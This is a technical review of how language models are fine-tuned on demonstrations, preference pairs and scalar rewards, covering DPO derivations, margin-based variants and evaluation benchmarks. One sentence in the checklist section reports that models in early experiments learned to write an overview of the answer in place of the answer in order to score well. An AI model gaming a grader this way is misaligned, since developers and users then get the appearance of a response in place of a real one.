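# Using reward signals beyond pairwise preferences when fine-tuning language models

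## How models learn from demonstrations and preference pairs

Given a passage, a language model computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by drawing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the passage and repeating. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text, which is called pretraining. A pretrained model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. For example, it may continue a question about the capital of France with more questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Fine-tuning is further training, on far less data, that gets the model to answer the question.

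Fine-tuning data often takes one of two forms. A demonstration is a prompt with an example of a good response. In a preference pair, a person or another model has marked one of two responses to the same prompt as chosen and the other as rejected. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the standard way to train on demonstrations, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known way to train directly on pairs. Both usually work offline, on responses collected beforehand. The main alternative is online reinforcement learning, in which the model produces new responses as it trains and an algorithm reinforces the ones that score well. Reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of the training of leading models, but Lambert still advises most practitioners to start with DPO and similar methods. The developers of Llama 3, Tülu 3 and Nemotron-4 340B all used DPO or a variant.

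Developers often have more information about a response than either objective can use, such as a rating out of ten or the result of an automated check on whether its code runs. Writing out the two objectives helps show where that information is lost.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Researchers call the model in training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Since the model writes one token at a time, the probability of a response of $T$ tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the SFT loss is that sum with its sign reversed, averaged over the dataset $D$ of demonstrations:

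$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

If the policy gives a token probability 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Training lowers the total loss, so it raises the probability of the example responses.

The formula is the same as in pretraining, but the data and a few settings differ, as Lambert explains. Developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to respond rather than to predict what users type. They also use a lower learning rate. For the open model OLMo 2, the peak rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. Training on about a million prompts can produce a model good enough for the later stages of training.

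This loss treats an excellent demonstration the same way as a barely acceptable one, so a developer who knows which is better can only keep or drop each example. The loss also uses no examples of what to avoid.

### From preferences to rewards

People often find it easier to compare two responses than to write a good one, and this is a large part of the appeal of preference pairs. But a comparison is only a label, and to learn from it one needs some account of how such labels arise. The usual account is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden scalar reward $r(x,y)$, a number for its quality, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one,

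$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A reward gap of 0.5 raises the probability for the higher-reward response to 62%, a gap of 1 raises it to 73%, and a gap of 5 raises it to 99.3%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so we can't tell from preferences alone whether two responses are both good or both bad.

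The classic use of this model is to train a separate reward model. Developers take a language model, attach a layer that outputs a single number, and adjust it to minimise $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the preference pairs. They then look for a policy that earns high reward without straying far from a frozen starting point, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the model that came out of SFT:

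$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\, y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence in the second term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes this difference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

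Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tackles this objective by trial and error, sampling responses, scoring them and updating the policy. The objective also has an exact solution on paper. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)$$

For any prompt, the quantity to maximise equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never above zero and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

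The best policy, $\pi^*$, multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$. If one response's reward is a point higher than another's, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. The partition function $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. Computing it requires a sum over every possible response, which makes $\pi^*$ impractical to use directly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses that are 100 tokens long.

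### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues got round the partition function by reading the solution backwards. Write $\rho^*(y)$ for the best policy's probability for response $y$ divided by the reference model's. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\rho^*(y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and subtraction removes it:

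$$r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) = \beta\log\rho^*(y_c) - \beta\log\rho^*(y_r)$$

It remains to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, insert the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and take the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed labels. That is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma(\hat\Delta_\theta)\big], \qquad \hat\Delta_\theta = \hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r), \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

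The quantity $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward of a response, and $\hat\Delta_\theta$ is the implicit reward gap. Training uses only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to two fixed responses, so it needs no reward model or sampling.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, a common default, and training moves the log-probability of the chosen response from −120 to −118 and that of the rejected one from −110 to −115. The implicit rewards are then 0.2 and −0.5, and the gap between them is 0.7. The gap and the loss would be the same if the chosen response fell to −125 and the rejected one to −122. Chosen responses can therefore lose probability during preference training, which researchers call likelihood displacement.

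Dropping the partition function doesn't change the preferences. Rafailov and colleagues proved that two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same best policy. But the partition function cancels only when comparing two responses to the same prompt. With a single scored response, $\beta\log Z(x)$ stays in the equation, so any method that learns from single scores has to estimate or avoid it.

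In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries of Reddit posts better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm.

### What a preference pair leaves out

How hard does DPO push on a given pair? The gradient of the loss for one pair, the direction and size of the change that training works from, is

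$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\hat\Delta_\theta)\;\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}$$

Gradient descent raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the factor $\beta\,\sigma(-\hat\Delta_\theta)$ weights each pair. This weight approaches $\beta$ when the policy's implicit reward for the rejected response is much higher than for the chosen one, and approaches zero when it is much lower.

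Suppose an annotator rated the responses in one pair 8.0 and 7.5, and those in another 8.0 and 3.0. Training starts with the policy as an exact copy of the reference model, so every probability ratio is 1, every implicit reward is 0 and both implicit reward gaps are 0. Since $\sigma(0)$ is one half, both pairs get the same weight of $\beta/2$, or 0.05 at the default setting, even though the ratings differ by half a point in the first pair and five points in the second.

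The ratings don't affect later training either. The weights shrink as the gaps grow (at a gap of 2 the weight is down to 0.012), but how fast they shrink depends on how easily the model can tell the two texts apart. The loss also has no target value for the gap. It keeps falling as the gap widens, so training keeps pushing the two texts apart for a near-tie as well as for a clear win.

The Bradley-Terry model can be used to estimate how much information is lost. If the ratings were the true rewards, annotators would choose the better response 62% of the time in the close pair and 99.3% of the time in the lopsided one. If a large panel labels each pair, the minority votes push the model in the opposite direction from the majority, so the average weight at the start of training is $\beta(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$, where $p$ is the share of votes for the better response. This weight is 0.012 for the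 close pair and 0.049 for the lopsided one, a fourfold difference. With one label per pair, the difference disappears, although conflicting labels on similar pairs can restore some of it.

A preference pair also doesn't record whether each response is good or bad. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that a pair may contain two good responses, two bad ones, or one of each. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other in every case, but they argue that this is justified only when one is good and the other bad. A model should imitate two good responses and unlearn two bad ones. The reward gap can distinguish responses of similar quality from a good response paired with a bad one, but it can't distinguish a pair rated 8.0 and 7.5 from a pair rated 3.0 and 2.5. That requires the individual scores.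 Viano and colleagues accept that plain preferences are easier to collect and less noisy than ratings, so a method that uses ratings has to handle rating errors.

Researchers have drawn on several sources for the missing information. Scalar rewards are numbers that score a single response and may come from a person, a reward model, an AI judge or a program. Other methods recover rewards from demonstrations by assuming that whoever wrote an example response was doing well by some unstated standard, then trying to infer that standard. Meta-level signals describe the training signal itself, such as how much an example should count or how good a judgment of a response was.

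### The benchmarks

Researchers mostly test whether the added signal helps by comparing the finished models on prompts with no single correct answer. Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so a strong language model usually judges the responses. Three benchmarks of this type are common.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, the oldest of these benchmarks. It has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths, coding and roleplay. Each question has a follow-up to test whether a model can sustain a conversation. GPT-4 grades the answers, usually from 1 to 10. Its judgments matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

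AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what users typed into an early chatbot demo. GPT-4 Turbo writes the baseline responses and also serves as the judge, giving the probability that the tested model's response is better than the baseline. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and 50% means parity with GPT-4 Turbo.

The judge favours long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo with its own standard responses, changing only the instruction about length. Its win rate was 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from which model wrote the response, how much longer it is than the baseline, and how hard the instruction is. They then set the length difference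 to zero and averaged the predictions over all the instructions. The result, called the length-controlled win rate, estimates how often the model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's. The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

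Arena-Hard takes its prompts from that same website. To build it, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, had a language model score 200,000 user prompts for qualities such as specificity and complexity, then kept 500 difficult ones, many of them technical. A judge, originally GPT-4 Turbo, compares each response with one from a baseline model, originally an early GPT-4, on a five-point scale. It makes each comparison twice, swapping the order of the responses, because judges tend to favour whichever comes first. A Bradley-Terry model then turns the 1,000 verdicts into a win rate.

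Recent papers use the second version of Arena-Hard, which has 500 new hard prompts. It also has a separate set of 250 creative writing prompts, described in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). On the hard prompts, the baseline is OpenAI's o3-mini and the judge is Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1, so scores are not comparable with those from the first version. Papers also choose their own judges. Viano and colleagues, for example, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Small differences call for caution even within one set-up, since Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found that repeating an identical Arena-Hard run moved the total by about a point and changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts.

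## Where scalar rewards come from and what they add to a preference

A training formula treats all scalar rewards alike, but rewards from different sources measure different things and fail in different ways.

### Human ratings

The simplest source of scalar rewards is an annotator who rates each response on a fixed scale. For the dataset *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 contractors rated responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Ratings scale better than comparisons because ten responses to a prompt need only ten ratings, but 45 comparisons to cover every pair.

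Annotators often disagree about which score to give. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. In the follow-up dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness started at 0.465. Clearer guidelines raised it to 0.706, and dropping the 10% of samples with the widest disagreements raised it to 0.791. Kappa for coherence reached only 0.428.

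A five-point scale is also coarse. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated two responses separately, then said which was better and by how much. The ratings and preferences mostly matched, with a correlation of 0.90. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one 45.5% of the time, so comparisons pick up differences that ratings miss. Judging the strength of a preference was no easier than rating, with agreement between annotators at a kappa of 0.489 before filtering.

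### Reward models

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so a reward model trained on pairs may give one response a 6 and a better response to another prompt a 4. Developers can instead train the model to predict human ratings, which ties its scores to the rating scale.

Training a reward model on ratings rather than pairwise preferences makes little difference to how well it ranks two responses to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using ratings and preferences for the same set of responses. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score, the rating-trained model scored 93.0% and the preference-trained model scored 91.5%. Weighting each pair by the strength of the preference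 raised the preference-trained model's score to 92.7%.

The choice matters more when scores have to be comparable across prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) trained small reward models on rated responses and used their scores to select the top 30% of responses from a pool covering 1,123 prompts. Some models learned each prompt's average rating as well as the differences within it, while others learned only the differences. At the larger of two model sizes, people had rated the first group's selections 0.12 points higher on the 0 to 4 scale, even though that group was slightly worse at ranking responses to the same prompt (75.3% against 76.1%).

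Models trained on pairs seem to pick up some of this information anyway. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed each prompt's average score from the outputs of six published reward models, three of them trained on pairs, and all six then selected worse responses. It is unclear how much this matters for fine-tuning, because in a preliminary test, models fine-tuned on data selected with and without the adjustment performed about the same.

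### AI judges and checklists

AI judges can grade both benchmark responses and training data. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), a widely used dataset, GPT-4 graded four responses to each prompt. It graded specific aspects of quality for all four together, which helped it apply the same standard to each, but it gave each response's overall score separately.

Judges tend to give many responses the same grade. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged ten grades per response from each of two recent Claude models and still found ties in 27% and 36% of the pairs they compared. A tied pair has a reward gap of zero, so its scores add nothing to the preference.

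One way to get finer scores is to ask the judge narrower questions. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a method for doing this with 130,000 prompts from real chatbot users:

1. Smaller models write responses of varying quality to a prompt. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then lists the ways a response could fail, turns them into yes/no requirements and gives each an importance weight from 0 to 100.
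2. The same large model grades a response on each requirement from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the average is the grade.
3. If a program can check the requirement exactly, such as whether a word appears three times, the large model writes one. The program gives 0 or 100, which is averaged with the judge's grade.
4. The weighted average over all the requirements is the response's score.

The researchers scored two responses per prompt, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one requirement, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them with DPO. For comparison, they repeated the training with pairs labelled by two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and by the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. They also tried SFT on the large model's responses.

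| Training | FollowBench | InFoBench | IFEval | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 72.5 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| SFT on the large model's responses | 69.9 | 73.5 | 64.1 | 32.6 | 33.3 |
| DPO, Skywork labels | 69.5 | 82.0 | 68.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| DPO, ArmoRM labels | 70.4 | 83.5 | 70.2 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| DPO, judge without checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 68.9 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
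| DPO, checklist labels | 75.3 | 84.1 | 72.6 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The first three benchmarks test whether a model follows detailed instructions. Checklists did best on all three, while Skywork did best on the two that measure general chat quality. Skywork is also much better than checklists at picking the preferred response on RewardBench, so accuracy there is a poor guide to how useful a scorer is for training. DPO used the checklist scores only to decide which response was better, so these results show that the labels were good, but not whether the size of the score gap would also have helped.

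Grading all the prompts with checklists took about four days on eight H100 chips. In early experiments, models learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer, so every checklist needed an added requirement that the response address the request directly.

### Programs

A program can compute a reward by checking whether a maths answer is right or whether code passes its tests. In the usual set-up, described in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), the model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and the reward depends only on the answer. This reward has a clear meaning, but a correct answer gets the same score whether the model guessed it or reasoned soundly. Wrong answers also all get the same score, however close they are to being right.

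A program applies its check exactly, but the check may cover less than the developer intended. One prompt in the checklist data asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting. A program meant to check whether the text was in Spanish gave full marks to a string of Spanish fragments mixed with Chinese characters and stray symbols. The judge without a checklist also gave it full marks, while the judge with a checklist gave it 0.

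### Why comparisons alone can pick the wrong model

Despite all these errors, developers may still need the numbers. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that, in the worst case, plain comparisons are not enough, however many developers collect. Ordinal data records which of two responses is better, and cardinal data records by how much.

Whitfill and Slocum start from a developer's preferences between whole models. If these preferences meet four standard conditions from decision theory (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), then there is a reward function $r$ such that the developer always prefers the model with the higher value of

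$$U(\pi) = \sum_{x}\sum_{y} \pi(y\mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

A theorem shows that no algorithm that uses only ordinal comparisons can pick the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of available models.

The proof uses only two models and two prompts. Suppose model A gives safer advice on a medical question and model B writes a more elegant answer to a history question. One developer runs a health service and values the medical improvement at 100 and the stylistic one at 0.2. Another runs a writing course and assigns the two values the other way round. Both agree that A is better on the medical prompt and B on the history prompt, so they produce identical datasets. An algorithm must choose the same model for both developers, which will be the wrong choice for one of them. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, since the two developers would give the same label every time.

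The result depends on a trade-off. If a third model gave both the safer medical advice and the more elegant history answer, comparisons would be enough to identify it. But a model has limited capacity and the KL penalty keeps it near its starting point, so some trade-offs are likely. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that 27% had a higher loss than at the start, even though the average loss fell.

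The proof also assumes that a person always gives the same answer to the same comparison, but real choices are noisy. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that this noise can be informative. If one person made each comparison many times and followed the Bradley-Terry model, how often they chose each response would reveal the size of every reward gap. However, preference datasets rarely contain such repeats and usually pool many people with different tastes. Gölz and colleagues proved that when each person makes only one comparison, there are populations for which no method achieves more than about 40% of the best possible average satisfaction, even if each person would pick their favourite response over their least favourite 99.3% of the time.

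Whitfill and Slocum have a further objection to inferring strength of preference from votes. Nearly everyone would prefer a response without a spelling mistake to the same response with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The vote shares are almost the same, but the second improvement matters far more. The formula for $U$ requires a measure of importance, and I find this a persuasive criticism of using Bradley-Terry rewards as that measure.

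### Asking how much an improvement is worth

To collect cardinal data, Whitfill and Slocum used a method from economics, showing annotators two responses and asking for the most they would hypothetically pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. Unlike a rating scale, money has equal steps, so an improvement worth $5 is worth five improvements of $1. Five annotators made the more than 25,000 judgments in the resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs. They reported that naming a price added roughly 6 to 10% to the time per comparison. On a small set of shared examples, they agreed with each other about 67% of the time.

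The corresponding training method, cardinal DPO, replaces the DPO loss with $(\hat\Delta_\theta - w)^2$, where $\hat\Delta_\theta$ is the policy's implicit reward gap and $w$ is the stated price after rescaling. This loss trains the gap toward $w$, so a large improvement influences the policy more than a small one. Whitfill and Slocum compared the two losses in three experiments.

In the first experiment, which involved no language model training, annotators saw two imaginary models that differed on three prompts, judged each prompt separately, and then said which model they preferred overall. Cardinal DPO favoured the model they preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO in 83.3%, a statistically significant difference. This is the most direct test of the theorem. However, Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising, which may have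 exaggerated the difference.

In the second experiment, a reward model labelled the data in place of human annotators. Cardinal DPO used the size of each reward gap, while DPO used only its sign. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, cardinal DPO achieved a 50% higher average reward, and it did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. But the same reward model also scored the results, so the experiment shows that the method can use accurate gaps, not how well it works when the labels contain human error.

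Real prices may well help, but the third experiment, which used them, is weak evidence that they do. Cardinal DPO ranked 51.6% of held-out pairs correctly and DPO 51.1%, both barely better than guessing. Weighting the pairs by price widened the difference to 56.7% against 52.8%. DPO did better on pairs that differed mainly in style, by 66.7% to 55.6%. On Arena-Hard, cardinal DPO won 5.9% of comparisons and DPO 3.8%. Both models lost to the GPT-4 baseline almost every time, and the difference of 2.1 points is about ten prompts out of 500. The setting of $\beta$ mattered more than the choice of loss, with cardinal DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs ranging from 34% to 65% across three values.

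Developers may be able to estimate the strength of a preference from how quickly an annotator chooses, without asking for a rating. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better, but some annotators are faster than others. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore ranks comparisons by speed only within groups, such as one annotator's comparisons, and trains a reward model to assign larger reward gaps between the two responses when the choice was faster. In simulations, it matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 61 to 83% of the data. The response times in those tests were synthetic, so the saving with real annotators could be smaller.

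### Can a reward model add information to its own training pairs?

Prices and response times add new measurements to a preference. Many methods instead get their reward gaps from a reward model trained on ordinary preference pairs. If the policy trains on the same pairs, it is hard to see what the reward model could add.

In one sense, a reward model adds nothing to the preference data it is trained on. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) note in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, by the data processing inequality from information theory, passing data through a reward model can lose information about people's preferences but never create it. They also proved that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum.

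Yet reward models help in practice. Swamy and colleagues used DPO to train a policy to summarise Reddit posts, and trained a reward model on the same preference pairs from the same starting point. They then sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and ran DPO on these new pairs. This online version beat ordinary DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate across a range of dataset sizes. The same procedure also improved a model already trained with DPO, without new human labels.

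One proposed explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Simpler rules take fewer examples to learn, so a reward model generalises better than a policy would from the same pairs, and its judgments can then be used to train the policy. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

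The explanation also predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. With two-word summaries, which require little planning, the online version gained about one percentage point at most. It gained nothing when they scored summaries by their word overlap with a human-written reference. Judging well by that standard requires having learned the reference, and a model that has learned it could simply write it out.

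*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the argument. A simple reward can require a complicated policy. A reward model only has to score complete responses, but a policy trained with DPO has to set the probability of each token, and the right probability for the first token depends on the rewards of everything that might follow it.

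Shi and colleagues compared reward modeling with DPO for two-token responses, where the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features of the first token. With $n$ preference pairs, the squared error in the estimated reward gaps shrinks like $k\log d/n$ for a suitable reward model and like $d/n$ for DPO. If 10 features out of 1,000 matter, the first quantity is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants. However, the faster rate applies to a method that directly restricts the number of features, which is generally impractical to compute at scale. The guaranteed error for the practical alternative shrinks only like $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is worse than $d/n$ on datasets large enough for the proof of DPO's limit to apply. In small experiments with GPT-2 Large, reward models learned preferences more accurately than DPO when data was scarce.

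A separate reward model can also make results worse. Shi and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, DPO does at least as well as RLHF when the policy model can represent the best policy but the reward model can't represent the true reward. RLHF does at least as well as DPO when the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy model can't represent the best policy.

A reward gap from a model trained on the same preference pairs is a prediction of how strongly people prefer one response to the other, based on how they labelled similar responses. It can smooth out labelling errors and extend to responses that nobody has compared, but the ordinal impossibility theorem still applies to it. A reward model trained on other people's judgments, a larger AI judge or a program that runs the code can supply information that the pairs lack. Many experiments use such scorers, so a gain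 over DPO may come from that extra information rather than from using scalar rewards.

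## Adding the reward gap to the preference loss as a margin

Suppose each preference pair comes with a reward gap $g$, the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. A simple way to use it is to make the policy separate the two responses by more when $g$ is larger. This takes one extra term in the DPO loss, a margin $m$ subtracted from the implicit reward gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\hat\Delta_\theta - m)\big]$$

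*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) uses this general form to cover several published methods, which differ in how they define the implicit reward and choose $m$. With $m = 0$ and the usual implicit reward, the form reduces to the DPO loss. Adding a margin doesn't change the direction of each pair's gradient, but it changes the gradient's weight to $\beta\,\sigma(m - \hat\Delta_\theta)$. This weight is $\beta/2$ when the implicit gap equals the margin, and it becomes small only when the gap is well above the margin.

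### Constant margins and offsets

The margin can be the same for every pair. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) uses a constant margin, $\gamma$, and replaces DPO's implicit reward with $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token, which removes the need for a reference model. The paper recommends a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5, with $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5. As $\gamma$ increased, the quality of the responses first improved and then got worse. SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 points on Arena-Hard, though these gains combine the effects of the margin and the new implicit reward. A constant margin adds no information about individual pairs, because it is the same for a pair rated 8.0 and 7.5 as for a pair rated 8.0 and 3.0.

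Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, made the margin depend on the reward gap. They justify the loss by supposing that Gumbel noise is added to each implicit reward. The chosen response then has the higher total with probability $\sigma(\hat\Delta_\theta)$, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Their method, ODPO, maximises the probability that its total is higher by more than the margin $m$, which is $\sigma(\hat\Delta_\theta - m)$.

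The argument doesn't determine how large $m$ should be. Amini and colleagues set it to $\alpha f(g)$, where $f$ is any increasing function, and used $m = \log g$ in their main experiments. This margin is negative when the gap is below 1. At the start of training, the weight on a pair is $\beta g/(1+g)$, which is $0.33\beta$ for a gap of 0.5 and $0.83\beta$ for a gap of 5, compared with $0.5\beta$ for both under DPO. Near-ties therefore get less weight than in DPO, and exact ties get none. The weights also depend on the rating scale, since multiplying every rating by ten adds 2.3 to every margin.

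In two of their three experiments, Amini and colleagues used a classifier to supply the scores. They trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and a 2.7-billion-parameter model to avoid toxic text, varying $\beta$ to see how much reward each method achieved at a given KL divergence from the starting model. ODPO's advantage was clearest when data was scarce. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while ODPO cut it almost by half. With 10,000 pairs, the two methods were much closer.

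The third experiment used human ratings of Reddit summaries on a seven-point scale. ODPO's win rate against DPO ranged from 48% to 62% across five sampling temperatures and averaged about 54%. The test set had only 100 prompts, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

The choice of $f$ also mattered. On the film reviews, models trained with the logarithm reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4. Models trained with the raw gap as the margin reached the same reward only at a divergence of about 1.

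*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) derives margins from judgments about which of two preferences is stronger, rather than from ratings. The policy's current implicit reward gap on the pair with the weaker preference becomes the margin for the other pair, and the training step treats that margin as a constant. The only extra computation is running the policy and the reference model on the weaker pair.

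### Deriving the margin from the reward

Viano and colleagues derive a margin from the KL-regularised objective instead of choosing a function by hand. They suppose that the policy should earn both the hidden reward $r$ behind the preference labels and the observed rating, written here as $s(x,y)$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[r(x,y) + \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,s(x,y)\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

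The new coefficient $\beta_1$ controls how much the ratings count, and a smaller value gives them more influence. The objective has the same form as before with a different reward, so its solution does too:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} + \frac{s(x,y)}{\beta_1}\Big)$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the hidden reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \log Z(x)\big] - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,s(x,y)$$

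As in DPO, the partition function disappears when we subtract the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's. Putting the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$ and inserting the difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss for Rating DPO, or RDPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\hat\Delta_\theta - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,g\Big)\Big]$$

The margin is now proportional to the reward gap. If $\beta$ and $\beta_1$ are both 0.1, the margin equals the gap. At the start of training, a pair with a gap of 0.5 then has a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(0.5)$, about $0.62\beta$, and a pair with a gap of 5 has a weight of about $0.99\beta$.

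The difference grows as training continues. Under DPO, the weight on any pair falls to $0.12\beta$ once the implicit gap reaches 2. Under RDPO, the weight falls to that level at an implicit gap of 2.5 for the close pair and 7 for the lopsided one. To reach these gaps, the log-probability of the chosen response has to rise relative to the rejected one by 25 in the close pair and 70 in the lopsided one.

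RDPO therefore changes the relative influence of the pairs, but every pair with a positive reward gap, even a near-tie, has a larger weight than it would have under DPO at the same implicit gap. The loss also keeps falling after the policy has passed the margin, so the margin doesn't act as a target.

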